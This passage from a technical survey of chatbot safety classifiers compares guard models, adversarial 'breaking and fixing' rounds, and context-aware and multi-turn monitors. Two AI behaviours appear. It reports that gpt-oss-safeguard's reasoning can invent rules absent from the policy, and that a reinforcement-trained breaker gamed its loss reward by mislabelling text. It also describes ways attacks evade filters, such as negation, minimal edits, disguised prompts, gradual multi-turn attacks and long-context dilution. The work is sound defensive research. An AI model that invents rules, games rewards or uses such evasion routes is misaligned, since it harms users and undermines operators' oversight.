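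HaloGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard is also smaller than the comparison suggests, because it includes only Qwen3Guard's strict mode, which averages 86.2%. The larger HaloGuard beats Qwen3Guard's best-mode average of 90.0% by about two points. Some of HaloGuard's advantage may also come from its training data resembling the benchmarks. The developers excluded the test messages but used the training portions of several benchmarks as style examples, including ToxicChat and WildGuard (a collection of ordinary and adversarial prompts). HaloGuard's largest gains over the listed rivals were on those two benchmarks.

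### Reasoning at length or answering at once

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard separates the policy from the model more fully than Llama Guard does. The developer supplies a written policy and a piece of text, and the model reasons in writing about how the policy applies before it gives a verdict. The policy does not have to concern safety, and OpenAI gives the example of a policy for finding posts about cheating on a gaming forum. The method comes from an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which OpenAI trained by rewarding it for reaching the same judgments as human experts.

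OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests the two models, which have roughly 120 and 20 billion parameters, on several policies at once. A model succeeds on a text only if it is right about every policy. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of the texts and the smaller on 43.6%, compared with about 32% for the general-purpose models OpenAI built them from, so the specialised training clearly helps. Safety Reasoner did best, at 52.2%, but still got at least one policy wrong on almost half the texts.

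The written reasoning lets a developer see where a policy is unclear and reword it. However, OpenAI warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that aren't in the policy supplied. The company also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better than a model reasoning from the policy.

GLiGuard, by contrast, is an encoder like BERT, meaning that it reads a whole text at once and produces numbers rather than words. It has only 0.3 billion parameters. Its input lists the names of the tasks and their possible labels, with a marker before each label, and ends with the message. A small network then turns the encoder's numbers at each marker into a score for that label. The model can therefore judge in a single pass whether a prompt is safe and assign it to any of 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak strategies.

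*GLiGuard* measures the gain in speed on one A100, a data-centre GPU. For a 64-token message, GLiGuard took 26 milliseconds and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 426. Model size explains only part of this gap, since the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard took 421 milliseconds and Google's 27-billion-parameter guard model, ShieldGemma, took 85. ShieldGemma writes only "Yes" or "No", while Qwen3Guard writes out its verdict and category token by token. Shortening a guard model's answer may therefore speed it up more than using a smaller model would.

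GLiGuard's average F1 was 87.7% on five sets of user prompts, one point below Qwen3Guard in strict mode. On replies, it averaged 82.7% to Qwen3Guard's 84.1%. The gap was much wider for replies in XSTest, which includes harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. GLiGuard scored 74.3% and Qwen3Guard 92.1%. GLiGuard's developers acknowledge that harmless trigger words can still cause it to make mistakes.

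### Choosing a design

The developers tested their models on different collections of benchmarks, so their averages aren't directly comparable. Most of them did report F1 on the two sets that Inan and colleagues had used:

| Model | Parameters | OpenAI's moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 73.5 | 51.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 8 billion | 68.8 | 68.9 |
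| Qwen3Guard, loose mode | 8 billion | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 20 billion | 82.9 | 79.9 |
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | 69.0 | not reported |
| HaloGuard 1.0, small | 0.8 billion | 83.7 | 83.5 |
| HaloGuard 1.0, large | 4 billion | 87.4 | 84.5 |

Switching Qwen3Guard from strict to loose mode changes its scores by 12 to 14 points, which is more than the gap between its loose mode and any version of HaloGuard or gpt-oss-safeguard. A builder should therefore check how closely a model's definition of harm matches the intended policy before comparing designs. Testing on a few hundred messages labelled under that policy would be a better guide than an average score on public benchmarks.

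If several models fit the policy, the choice may depend on speed. When every message must pass the classifier before the chatbot can answer, a delay of 26 milliseconds is easier to accept than one of 426. Speed also affects cost. At the highest rates in GLiGuard's speed test, one A100 GPU would process a million messages in about 66 minutes with GLiGuard and in nearly 15 hours with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Models that write out their reasoning need even more computing power. In some recent launches, OpenAI devoted up to 16% of its total computing to safety reasoning. A small operator can still run the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard, which TechInformed says fits on a GPU with 16 gigabytes of memory.

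If the policy changes often, it makes sense to use a model that reads it at run time. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator can edit the policy document and test the new rule the same day. OpenAI recommends this approach for harms that are new, fast-changing or subtle, and for developers with too few examples to train a classifier. If the policy is stable, training a dedicated classifier makes more sense. Training can be quick, since the small HaloGuard took eight hours on two H100 GPUs and the larger one took 31. But a change in policy also means generating and checking new examples, which probably takes longer than the training.

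Builders can also combine designs. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers to find messages on the topic, then runs Safety Reasoner only on those. This saves most of the computation that reasoning would require, but messages that the first classifier misses never reach the reasoning model. If the first stage catches 90% of unsafe messages and the second catches 95% of those it receives, together they catch about 86%. The first classifier therefore needs very high recall, even if it sends many harmless messages for review.

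## Rounds of breaking and fixing

Dinan and colleagues' first classifier did well on Wikipedia comments, but when crowdworkers set out to fool it, 74% of their messages got through. The researchers then ran three rounds of attack and retraining on single messages. They also ran a control to test whether any improvement came from the attacks themselves.

### The 2019 game

The crowdworkers had to write messages that they considered offensive but that the classifier would mark as safe. They could earn up to five points. They saw the classifier's result after each message, and if it had marked the message as offensive, they could try once more for the same point. Half the time, the researchers also suggested a topic, such as bowling, Gouda cheese or Arnold Schwarzenegger, to make the messages more varied. The points had no cash value, but the researchers paid bonuses for good effort.

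In round 1, a message had to fool only the first version of the classifier, which was trained on Wikipedia comments. From round 2 onwards, it had to fool both that version and the latest one. The latest version was nearly always harder to fool, and fewer than 1% of messages fooled it without also fooling the first.

Each round had the same steps:

1. Crowdworkers wrote messages until the researchers had 1,000 that met the rule.
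2. The researchers kept 800 for training, 100 for tuning and 100 for testing.
3. They added nine safe messages for every offensive one. The safe messages came from friendly conversations between strangers, and two crowdworkers had checked each of them.
4. They trained a new classifier on the Wikipedia comments plus the messages from every round so far.

Extra training data might improve a classifier no matter who wrote it. To test this, the researchers collected another 3,000 offensive messages from crowdworkers who were not trying to fool a model. They trained a second series of classifiers on this standard data, with the same quantities of data and the same share of safe messages as in the first series.

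### What the breakers wrote

The workers' average score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in round 1 to 2.56 in round 2 and 1.6 in round 3. They had two tries at each point, so the success rate per message was lower, at 74% in round 1, 31% in round 2 and 18% in round 3.

The breakers' scores seem to have fallen mainly because the classifier improved, not because the breakers grew tired or less inventive. In round 3, the first version flagged only 17% of the workers' messages, while the latest version flagged 81% of the same messages. However, the game didn't test whether the classifier wrongly flagged harmless messages. Breakers wrote only offensive ones, so a program that flagged everything would have held them to a score of zero.

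To see how the attacks differed from ordinary abuse, annotators examined 100 messages of each kind without knowing which was which:

| Feature | Standard data | Adversarial data, round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 13% | 0% |
| Other offensive words, such as "idiot" | 12% | 5% |
| Negation | 12% | 23% |
| Figurative language | 11% | 19% |
| Needs knowledge of the world | 8% | 14% |
| Sarcasm | 3% | 6% |

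One breaker wrote of "snakes hiding in the grass", which contains no offensive word. Other messages were offensive only to a reader who knew, for example, that many cultures object to eating cats. With samples of 100 messages, some of the smaller gaps in the table could be due to chance. The full data support the gap for negation, since the word "not" appears in 2.8% of the standard messages, 5.8% of those from round 1 and 9.8% from round 3.

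The targets changed as well. Bullying fell from 60% of the standard sample to 28% of the adversarial one, and attacks on protected groups rose from 16% to 25%.

### What the retrained classifiers caught

The table compares the first version with the two classifiers that had three rounds of extra data. The scores are unsafe-class F1.

| Test messages | First version | With standard data | With adversarial data |
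|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 83.4 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Standard data | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial, round 1 | 0 | 68.6 | 78.2 |
| Adversarial, round 2 | 0 | 31.8 | 62.1 |
| Adversarial, round 3 | 0 | 13.7 | 59.9 |
| Adversarial, all rounds | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The first version scores zero, however good it is in general, because the researchers kept only messages it had marked safe. For the same reason, the classifier trained on round 1 scores zero on round 2, and the one trained on rounds 1 and 2 scores zero on round 3. Comparing 0 with 67.6 therefore exaggerates the progress.

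A control classifier trained on standard data gives a better idea of how much adversarial data helps. Out of 300 adversarial test messages, the control caught 86 and the classifier trained on adversarial data caught 195. Even this comparison is biased towards the second classifier, because its training messages came from the same three rounds as the test messages.

Training on old attacks helped against new ones, but most still got through. A classifier trained on round 1 alone caught 22 of the 100 test messages from round 3. The control classifier caught 8, although it had learned from three times as many new messages. The final version missed half of the round 3 test messages despite having trained on others from that round. When the researchers next let breakers reply within a conversation, the average score rose again, to 2.89.

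### The cost in false alarms

On the original Wikipedia test set, three rounds of adversarial data raised recall from 81.5% to 86.1% but lowered precision from 85.3% to 71.4%. The number of false alarms for every 100 correct flags is:

100 × (1 − precision) / precision

The number of false alarms per 100 offensive comments caught rose from about 17 to about 40. For every 1,000 offensive comments in the traffic, the final version catches 861 instead of 815 and raises about 346 false alarms instead of 141. That is between four and five additional false alarms for each additional catch.

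Most of this loss of precision comes from the adversarial messages rather than from extra training. The control, trained on standard data instead, still had 82.2% precision on Wikipedia comments, or about 22 false alarms per 100 correct flags. The classifier with adversarial data also raised more false alarms on the standard test set, which has 300 offensive messages and 2,700 safe ones. It caught 275 of the offensive messages and wrongly flagged about 82 safe ones, while the control caught 256 and wrongly flagged about 26.

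The classification threshold may be part of the problem. Dinan and colleagues adjusted the final bias to get the best F1 on adversarial validation messages, which may have made the classifier flag too many ordinary ones. A higher threshold would raise precision somewhat and lower recall, but they don't report by how much.

The training data may also have led the classifier to rely on misleading features. The data combined devious insults with friendly small talk about hobbies and jobs. A classifier could do well on that mixture by treating negation or an odd metaphor as a sign of offence, since few of the safe messages would contain either. One remedy is to have breakers also write harmless messages that the classifier wrongly flags.

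### Attacking in both directions

Vidgen and colleagues ran four rounds of breaking and fixing on a hate speech classifier. They first trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on 468,928 entries from 11 public datasets. Twenty trained annotators then wrote 41,255 entries over about four months, 54% of them hateful. An annotator could fool the classifier with hateful text it missed or harmless text it flagged. The researchers also kept the entries that failed to fool it, whereas the 2019 study had kept only successful attacks.

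From round 2 onwards, half of each round consisted of minimal edits, in which an annotator changed an existing entry just enough to reverse its correct label. Replacing "black people" with "the local council", for example, can turn hate speech into a complaint about local government. Other edits negated an attack or quoted it to condemn it. As with HaloGuard's pairs of harmful and harmless requests, a classifier can't separate the two versions by vocabulary alone.

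The annotators' instructions also changed between rounds. In round 1 they relied on their own ideas. In round 2 they received a list of known weaknesses, such as rhetorical questions, spaces between letters, and angry remarks about objects. In rounds 3 and 4 they modelled their entries on real hateful posts, and in round 4 each annotator focused on one target group.

Round 2 had several problems. Annotators used fill-in-the-blank templates, which the researchers later banned, to fool the current classifier, but a retrained one could classify these entries easily. Some annotators also wrote unrealistic entries to fit the weakness on their list.

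The classifier had also partly learned the habits of individual annotators, a less visible problem. It did well when the same people had written the training and test entries, but substantially worse when the researchers tested it on entries by new people. They therefore rebuilt the test sets so that about half the entries came from annotators absent from the training data. Dinan and colleagues describe no such separation, so their scores on adversarial data may overstate how well their classifier handles attacks by new people.

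The share of entries that fooled the classifier fell from 54.7% in round 1 to 34.3% in round 2, 27.8% in round 3 and 27.7% in round 4. Vidgen and colleagues argue that this understates the classifier's improvement because the annotators were also improving. Across the rounds where annotators recorded the type of hate, the classifier missed 55% of entries that supported hateful entities and 46% of those expressing animosity, but only 18% of threats.

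Scores on the fixed test sets show where the gains came from. They are given in macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for hate and non-hate.

| Training data | Test: round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | 44.8 | 54.4 | 66.1 | 60.9 |
| The same plus round 1 | 90.2 | 66.1 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| The same plus rounds 1 and 2 | 91.4 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 74.8 |
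| The same plus rounds 1 to 3 | 92.0 | 78.0 | 75.9 | 76.0 |
| Round 2 alone | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |

The last column of the first four rows is the most useful, because none of those classifiers had trained on round 4. Training on earlier rounds raised the score from 60.9 to 76.0, so it helped against attacks that annotators had not yet written. Nearly all of that gain came from adding round 2. Adding round 1 doubled the score on round 1's test set but didn't improve the round 4 score, and adding round 3 raised it by about one point. A classifier trained on round 2 alone did almost as well on the last two test sets as one trained on everything before round 4.

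This suggests that what the breakers do within a round matters more than the number of rounds. Round 2 introduced both the minimal edits and the list of weaknesses, so it's hard to tell which caused the improvement.

### Testing for particular weaknesses

A developer can't tell from a single F1 score which kinds of message a classifier gets wrong. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck* to test English hate speech classifiers in more detail. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, then wrote 29 tests containing 3,728 short cases. Eighteen tests contain different expressions of hate, including threats, slurs and deliberate misspellings. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die".

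The researchers left out jokes and other material on which people disagree. Five annotators judged each case, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.93, compared with the usual values of around 0.5 for hate speech. If a classifier disagrees with the label on one of these cases, the classifier is therefore almost certainly wrong.

Google's Perspective API detected every direct threat in the test, but it also labelled most condemnations of hate as hateful. It was right on only 15.6% of sentences that quoted a hateful statement to denounce it, and on only 3.8% of sentences that negated one. Röttger and colleagues point out that errors like these penalise people who argue against hate. A BERT classifier trained on labelled tweets misclassified hate against women about twice as often as hate against other groups.

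On HateCheck, the accuracy of Vidgen and colleagues' classifier rose from 60% before their first round to 95% for the version trained on rounds 1 to 3. The starting score was very low, since a program that flags everything would be right on the 69% of cases that are hateful. Perspective scored 77%. The final version did about equally well on hateful cases (95%) and harmless ones (93%), so the improvement didn't come simply from flagging more text. After round 1, the classifier had been right on 91% of the hateful cases but only 67% of the harmless ones.

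The classifier did improve, but the 95% figure probably overstates its performance. The list of weaknesses that annotators received in round 2 overlaps with much of what HateCheck tests, and Vidgen worked on both projects. He and his colleagues found that 21 entries, a tiny share of the data, matched HateCheck cases when capitals and punctuation were ignored. Other entries could resemble the test cases without matching them.

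HateCheck's cases are also short, averaging about nine words, and most come from templates. As Röttger and colleagues warn, a good result shows only that a classifier lacks a particular weakness. The classifier may still fail on the same problem in longer or messier text. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the method to ten languages, with 25 tests for Mandarin and 27 for each of the others.

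### Whether the benefit reaches ordinary messages

All this evidence supports using adversarial data to defend against further attacks. It is less clear whether the data also improves a classifier's performance on messages from people who aren't trying to fool it. The two most careful experiments on this question come from other language tasks.

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) studied systems that find the answer to a question in a short passage. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions either to fool one of two models or with no model present. All groups saw the same passages, and the researchers trained models on equal numbers of questions from each group, so any difference in results came from how the questions were collected.

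Training on adversarial questions usually helped on other adversarial test sets. On those sets, the model RoBERTa answered roughly 6 to 10 percentage points more questions exactly right than it did after training on standard questions. On 12 datasets from other sources, training on standard questions mostly worked better. For BERT, it was significantly better on nine of the 12, and by more than 10 points on six of those. One exception was DROP, whose creators had also collected it adversarially.

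Kaushik and colleagues found a likely reason in the questions. Workers soon noticed what the models were good at and avoided it. For example, they wrote far fewer questions beginning with "when" and more that needed arithmetic. Training on these questions prepares a model for an unusual mixture.

Their results are also evidence against keeping only the successful attacks. On SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia articles, BERT gave exact answers to 42.6% of questions after training on worker-written questions that had fooled it. It reached 51.9% after training on a random sample of all the questions workers wrote to try to fool it, and 56.4% after training on standard questions. Adding the 23,100 original training questions raised the scores to 47.6%, 53.4% and 57.0%, which narrowed the gap.

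Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, thought earlier studies had stopped too soon. They ran 20 rounds on a task in which a model decides whether a sentence follows from a paragraph. One group of crowdworkers tried to fool a model that the researchers retrained after every round, another tried to fool a model that never changed, and a third worked without a model. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round about the same ten paragraphs. Other workers checked the labels.

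For the test, experts wrote about 1,000 varied sentences on those paragraphs without trying to fool a model. Training on standard data gave the best results for the first four rounds, but its results then levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against a changing model was right 84.4% of the time and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on standard data. Adversarial sentences cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues judged them better value in the long run. Training on adversarial sentences also improved a newer type of model that no worker had attacked, though by less.

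The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because their methods differed. Kaushik and colleagues collected a single round of data against fixed models and tested on unfamiliar datasets, while Wallace and colleagues collected 20 rounds and tested on new sentences about familiar paragraphs. When Wallace and colleagues also tested on outside datasets, adversarial data gave no advantage but did no harm. Neither study found that adversarial data makes a model better at unfamiliar material in general.

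The 2019 study ran three rounds, which is within the early period when Wallace and colleagues found standard data ahead, and its control did have the higher F1 on the standard test set, 88.0% against 83.7%. But some chatbot users try to get abuse past a filter, whereas few people try to trick a question-answering system, so a safety classifier has to withstand attacks in ordinary use. Adversarial data also raised recall on standard messages, from 85.3% with the control to 91.7%, which means its lower F1 came from false alarms.

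The practical approach is to train on both adversarial and standard data, and to include harmless messages that are hard to classify. On their project page, Dinan and colleagues give an example mixture of 60% Wikipedia comments, 20% adversarial data and 20% standard data. They don't report how it compares with adversarial data alone, but Kaushik and colleagues' results suggest that the mixture should perform better on ordinary messages.

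### Models as breakers

Human breakers are slow. Vidgen and colleagues needed 20 trained people, daily meetings and support for staff who spent their days reading hateful content. A language model can produce 10,000 attacks without any of that, and developers of guard models have started using language models as breakers. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, kept human breakers but gave them software tools.

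The main difficulty is knowing whether a machine-made attack has the right label. Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple faced this problem in *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025), where they used a 7-billion-parameter language model as the breaker against a 300-million-parameter classifier. They measured the classifier's loss on each training example and discarded the 20% with the highest loss, which were probably mislabelled. They then trained the breaker on the remaining examples with above-average loss. The breaker wrote 10,000 new examples, and the classifier trained on those.

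The researchers then trained the breaker with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to increase its reward. The reward was the classifier's loss, which is higher when the classifier's prediction is further from the label. But the loss is also high when the prediction is right and the label is wrong. The breaker began to write unsafe text when asked for safe text, and safe text when asked for unsafe text, and the classifier then trained on these false labels.

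| Stage of training | F1 on ToxicChat | Area under precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| Before the breaker's examples | 68.6 | 0.737 |
| After 10,000 examples | 57.2 | 0.783 |
| After reinforcement learning | 56.6 | 0.776 |
| After more reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 0.694 |

When F1 first dropped, the area under the curve rose, which means the classifier had become better at ranking unsafe messages above safe ones. F1 fell because the threshold was now in the wrong place, and a developer could fix that by moving it. By the last row, both measures had fallen below their starting values, so a new threshold wouldn't be enough.

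Results were better on other benchmarks. After the first 10,000 examples, F1 rose from 81.8% to 84.8% on WildGuard and from 83.9% to 87.4% on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. Ilin and colleagues found that the gains stopped after one iteration. The HarmBench gain is weak evidence because, as they note, the benchmark contains no safe messages, so a classifier can raise its score just by flagging more messages.

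A safer approach is to start from messages with known labels and have the breaker change only the wording. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for a Chinese guard model in *CHILLGuard*. Their breaker wrote four new versions of each message, and a model scored each version's quality from 1 to 5. They then trained the breaker to prefer well-written versions that fooled the classifier over versions that the classifier got right. A garbled sentence might also fool a classifier, but it would teach the breaker little about how people write. In each of three iterations, they retrained the guard from scratch to keep it from overfitting to repeated examples.

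The finished model has an F1 of 89.8% on its developers' own test set, compared with about 77% for Qwen3Guard in strict mode. Much of that lead could come from the policy and the data rather than the breaker. Yu and colleagues built their training and test sets by the same process, using 31 categories based on Chinese regulations. Qwen3Guard's developers didn't design it to follow those categories.

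*DARWIN* (2026) describes a breaker that disguises both harmful and harmless prompts. It tries several versions of each prompt until the guard model misclassifies one, and the guard then trains on that version with the original label. If only the harmful prompts had strange formats, the guard could learn to block strange formats. The 2019 training data had much the same imbalance, since only the offensive messages came from people trying to deceive a classifier. Disguising a prompt can change its meaning, so developers who reuse the original labels should have people check a sample.

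DARWIN's guard starts from Qwen3Guard. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard had the best overall accuracy, at 85.3%. Its accuracy was 91.0% on prompts from public benchmarks but only 33.8% on new ones, and the other models' accuracy also fell substantially on the new prompts.

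Young suggests that the public prompts may have been in the models' training data. The new prompts might also be harder. Judging from the overall figures, there were only about 145 of them, but a gap of 57 points is too large to blame on a small sample. Developers who use a model as a breaker should therefore test the result on attacks from people or models that had no part in the training.

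## Judging a message by the conversation around it

A classifier that reads one message at a time has to give the same reply the same label in every conversation, however many rounds of attack and retraining it has been through. Dinan and colleagues showed this limit with the reply "Yes, you should definitely do it!" The reply is kind to someone thinking of learning the piano, but dangerous as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?"

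### The fourth round of the 2019 study

In the fourth round, the researchers showed crowdworkers part of a friendly conversation between two strangers. The workers had to continue it with an offensive reply that both the first classifier and the one from round 3 would mark as safe. They again had two tries to earn each of five points. Their average score, which had fallen to 1.6 in round 3, rose to 2.89.

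Workers could use the conversation to imply an insult instead of stating it. In one example, a speaker who loves to cook asks whether the other speaker cooks too, and the other says they prefer reading. The worker replies, "reading the menu doesnt count". Workers also needed fewer words, averaging 37 characters per message compared with 46 in round 3.

A table in the paper's appendix lists the share of fourth-round messages that got past both classifiers as 76.8%, which doesn't fit the reported score of 2.89 out of 5. At that rate, a worker with two tries would win each point with a probability of 1 − (1 − 0.768)², or about 0.95, and would score about 4.7. The same calculation comes within about 0.1 of the reported score in each of the other three rounds. The fourth-round score implies that about 35% of messages got through, so the 76.8% figure is best ignored.

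The researchers collected 3,000 of these replies, added nine safe ones for each, and trained new classifiers with and without the preceding conversation. One version of BERT received the conversation and the reply as a single run of text. Another used segment embeddings, which mark each token as belonging to the history or to the reply:

input for a token = word embedding + segment embedding

All tokens in the history share one segment embedding (a list of numbers), and all tokens in the reply share another. This helps the classifier distinguish a rude reply from a polite reply to a rude message. BERT had already learned to use these embeddings in its original training, which required predicting whether one passage followed another.

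| Classifier | F1 without context | F1 with context |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | 37.1 | 23.6 |
| BERT, no segment embeddings | 56.8 | 60.5 |
| BERT with segment embeddings | 59.0 | 66.4 |

The scores are averages over five training runs. FastText did worse with context, probably because an eight-word reply has little effect on its average of word vectors once the history is included. Adding context raised BERT's score by 3.7 points without segment embeddings and by 7.4 points with them.

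BERT scored 59.0 without the conversation as input, so the replies alone accounted for much of its success. The safe replies were small talk, as in the earlier rounds, so a sarcastic remark may stand out even when its target is unclear. The researchers stopped after this round, so they didn't test whether workers could still beat a classifier that uses the context.

### Replies that look harmless on their own

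Sun and colleagues built DiaSafety to remove that clue. Annotators first saw each reply alone, and the researchers kept only replies that seemed safe. Annotators or an automatic labelling tool then judged the reply together with the message before it. The finished set has 11,492 pairs, 45% of them unsafe, mostly from Reddit, with others from existing datasets and chatbots. The unsafe replies fall into five categories:

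- Offending the user covers indirect insults, such as answering "You are totally a troll" with "Aren't you?"
- Risk ignorance covers replies that overlook a danger to the user's mental or physical health, such as agreeing that suicide is an option.
- Unauthorized expertise covers medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot.
- Toxicity agreement covers replies that endorse a harmful remark, such as "I agree" after the user praises an act of violence.
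- Biased opinion covers prejudice that depends on the context, such as "I bet the people there are pretty lazy" after the user mentions Cape Verde.

The researchers then tested existing classifiers on the set, including Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier.

| Classifier | Text it received | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | none | 50.8 |
| Detoxify | reply | 40.1 |
| Perspective API | reply | 40.8 |
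| Perspective API | message and reply | 58.3 |
| Detoxify | message and reply | 59.3 |
| Trained on BBF data | message and reply | 59.3 |
| Trained on BAD data | message and reply | 66.5 |
| Detoxify, further trained on DiaSafety | message and reply | 79.9 |
| RoBERTa, trained on DiaSafety | message and reply | 85.7 |

The classifier trained on the 2019 data did no better than Detoxify, which was not trained on conversations and received both messages as one text. Sun and colleagues suggest that conversational datasets contain many replies that are offensive by themselves. A model can learn to spot these replies and ignore the context. The last two rows are consistent with this, since a model that had first learned to detect openly toxic text scored almost six points lower than one that hadn't.

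The top-scoring classifier had an advantage because it trained on pairs from the same collection as the test. Its F1 was 94.5% for both unauthorized expertise and toxicity agreement, 85.2% for offending the user, 77.2% for risk ignorance and 66.0% for biased opinion. The two highest scores were for the two categories that the researchers labelled automatically, and another model may reproduce such labels more easily than human judgments.

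Context matters more for some categories than for others. When the researchers removed the user's message, average F1 for naming the category fell from 84.0% to 70.6%. F1 fell by 22 points for offending the user but by less than four for unauthorized expertise, since medical advice is recognizable without the question.

Sun and colleagues recommend a two-step check. Detoxify first checks the reply alone and flags anything openly offensive. If the reply passes, a second classifier trained on DiaSafety checks it together with the user's message. The first step can use the large existing datasets of toxic text, while the second is trained only on cases where the reply's safety depends on the context.

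They used this check on three chatbots of the time, and all three had more trouble with context-sensitive unsafe replies than with openly offensive ones. BlenderBot was the safest overall, but it tended to agree with toxic remarks, possibly because its developers had trained it to show empathy. DiaSafety's main limitation is that it includes only one preceding message, so it can't test a classifier on harm that depends on anything the user wrote before that.

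### Checking a reply as the chatbot writes it

Large developers now apply the same principle in production. Anthropic's exchange classifier judges each part of a reply in light of the conversation while the chatbot is still writing (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *Constitutional Classifiers++*). Paid testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries to a system with separate input and output classifiers, and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The second rate is about half the first, though two failures are too few for a precise comparison. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation, but later changes, including a first stage that takes little computation, reduced its total by a factor of more than 40.

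*AERIC* (2026) describes a much smaller monitor that doesn't read text at all. It uses the chatbot's hidden states, the lists of numbers that the chatbot computes anyway as it produces each token. From these it calculates three scores:

- a hazard score for whether harmful text is about to begin
- a support score for signs that the reply is cautious or calming
- a drift score for how far the reply is moving in an unsafe direction, which the monitor learned by comparing safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt

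The monitor adds the hazard score and a weighted drift score, then subtracts a weighted support score. It averages the result with earlier values so that one unusual token doesn't set off an alarm. The support score matters because a compassionate reply to someone in distress can resemble a harmful one. On a set of harmful and harmless advice, combining it with the hazard score raised the monitor's AUROC from 0.69 to 0.84. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random unsafe example above a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5.

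DiaSafety is still difficult for general-purpose guard models. ShieldGemma's AUROC on it was 0.49, while WildGuard and the streaming version of Qwen3Guard both scored between 0.68 and 0.69. AERIC reached 0.71 with one chatbot and 0.72 with another. Its lead is small, and the margins of error overlap, but it added only 2.3% to the time needed to write a reply, compared with 79% for the streaming Qwen3Guard.

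AERIC needs access to the chatbot's internal calculations, so a company that rents a chatbot through an online service can't use it. It produces only a warning, and the operator has to decide whether to stop the reply, reword it or ask a person. It also follows only a single reply, so it doesn't track risk over a long conversation.

### Harm that builds over many turns

A classifier that sees each message together with its reply can still miss harm that builds up over several exchanges. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026) give the example of a chatbot that reveals one harmless fact about a person at a time until the facts together identify them. They track three signals: how far the conversation has drifted from its original purpose, how much sensitive information the chatbot has disclosed, and whether it is refusing less often.

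A fixed weighted average of the three signals was barely useful, with an AUROC of about 0.60. A small neural network that also used features such as reply length reached 0.919 on 972 conversations with human-written attacks. But the smallest Qwen3Guard, given the whole transcript, scored 0.997 on the same conversations, and Llama Guard 3 scored 0.695. A good guard model that reads the whole transcript may therefore make hand-designed signals unnecessary, at least in conversations with only three user messages.

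These scores can be misleading because attacks and ordinary conversations often come from different sources. Mishra and colleagues found an extreme case in CoSafe, an existing dataset, where every gradual attack had three user messages and every comparison conversation had one. A program that only counted user messages would get a perfect score on it.

Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026), in *Conf-Guard*, focus on when to stop a conversation: their system calculates a safety score after each turn and ends the conversation if the score falls to a threshold. The score can combine a guard model's output with a measure of how unusual the latest message or reply is, based on its distance from the five most similar ones in a set of harmless conversations.

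To set the threshold, the operator collects *n* attack conversations and marks where each first becomes unsafe. If the operator wants to stop a share γ of attacks in time, the threshold must stop at least this share of the collected ones:

γ × (n + 1) / n

With 60 attacks and a target of 90%, the required share is 91.5%, so the threshold has to stop 55 of the 60 before the user sees an unsafe reply. The system then has at least a 90% chance of stopping a new attack of the same kind in time, averaged over the possible collections of attacks. The guarantee doesn't cover harmless conversations, so a system that ended every conversation immediately would also meet it.

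Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared how many attacks succeed against each system when it wrongly stops 5% of harmless conversations. They used separate validation data to choose the best version of Conf-Guard for each dataset.

| Source of the attacks | Llama Guard 3, latest turn | Llama Guard 3, with history | Best other classifier | Conf-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 40.7% | 37.2% | 31.4% | 19.8% |
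| Gemini | 22.6% | 60.6% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| GPT | 22.1% | 42.8% | 5.8% | 3.8% |

Conf-Guard did best on two of the three sets, but its success against machine-written attacks poorly predicts how well it handles human-written ones. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to comply more readily, 47.2% of the human-written attacks succeeded. The guarantee also depends on new attacks resembling the collected ones. When the researchers set the threshold using some attack strategies and tested it on others, the promised rate held in most but not all cases.

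Most of the guard models used in Conf-Guard are designed to judge one turn at a time, so they read only the latest turn. Llama Guard 3 can also read the history, but the 1-billion-parameter version in the test let through about twice as many GPT-written attacks with the history as without it. But other detectors benefit from history. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) reports that its detector's accuracy rose from 77.2% to 89.3% when it read all the user's messages so far instead of only the current one. The share of harmless conversations it flagged fell from 51.2% to 22.0%, which is still far too high for most services. Developers should test a guard model with and without the history before deciding to include it.

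### The cost of long histories

Guard models can miss harmful text in a long conversation history. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short safe and unsafe texts inside harmless Wikipedia passages of different lengths. Across 15 guard models and settings, average recall of the unsafe texts fell by about 50 percentage points as the total length grew from 256 words to about 32,000. The guards mostly continued to recognize safe texts as safe.

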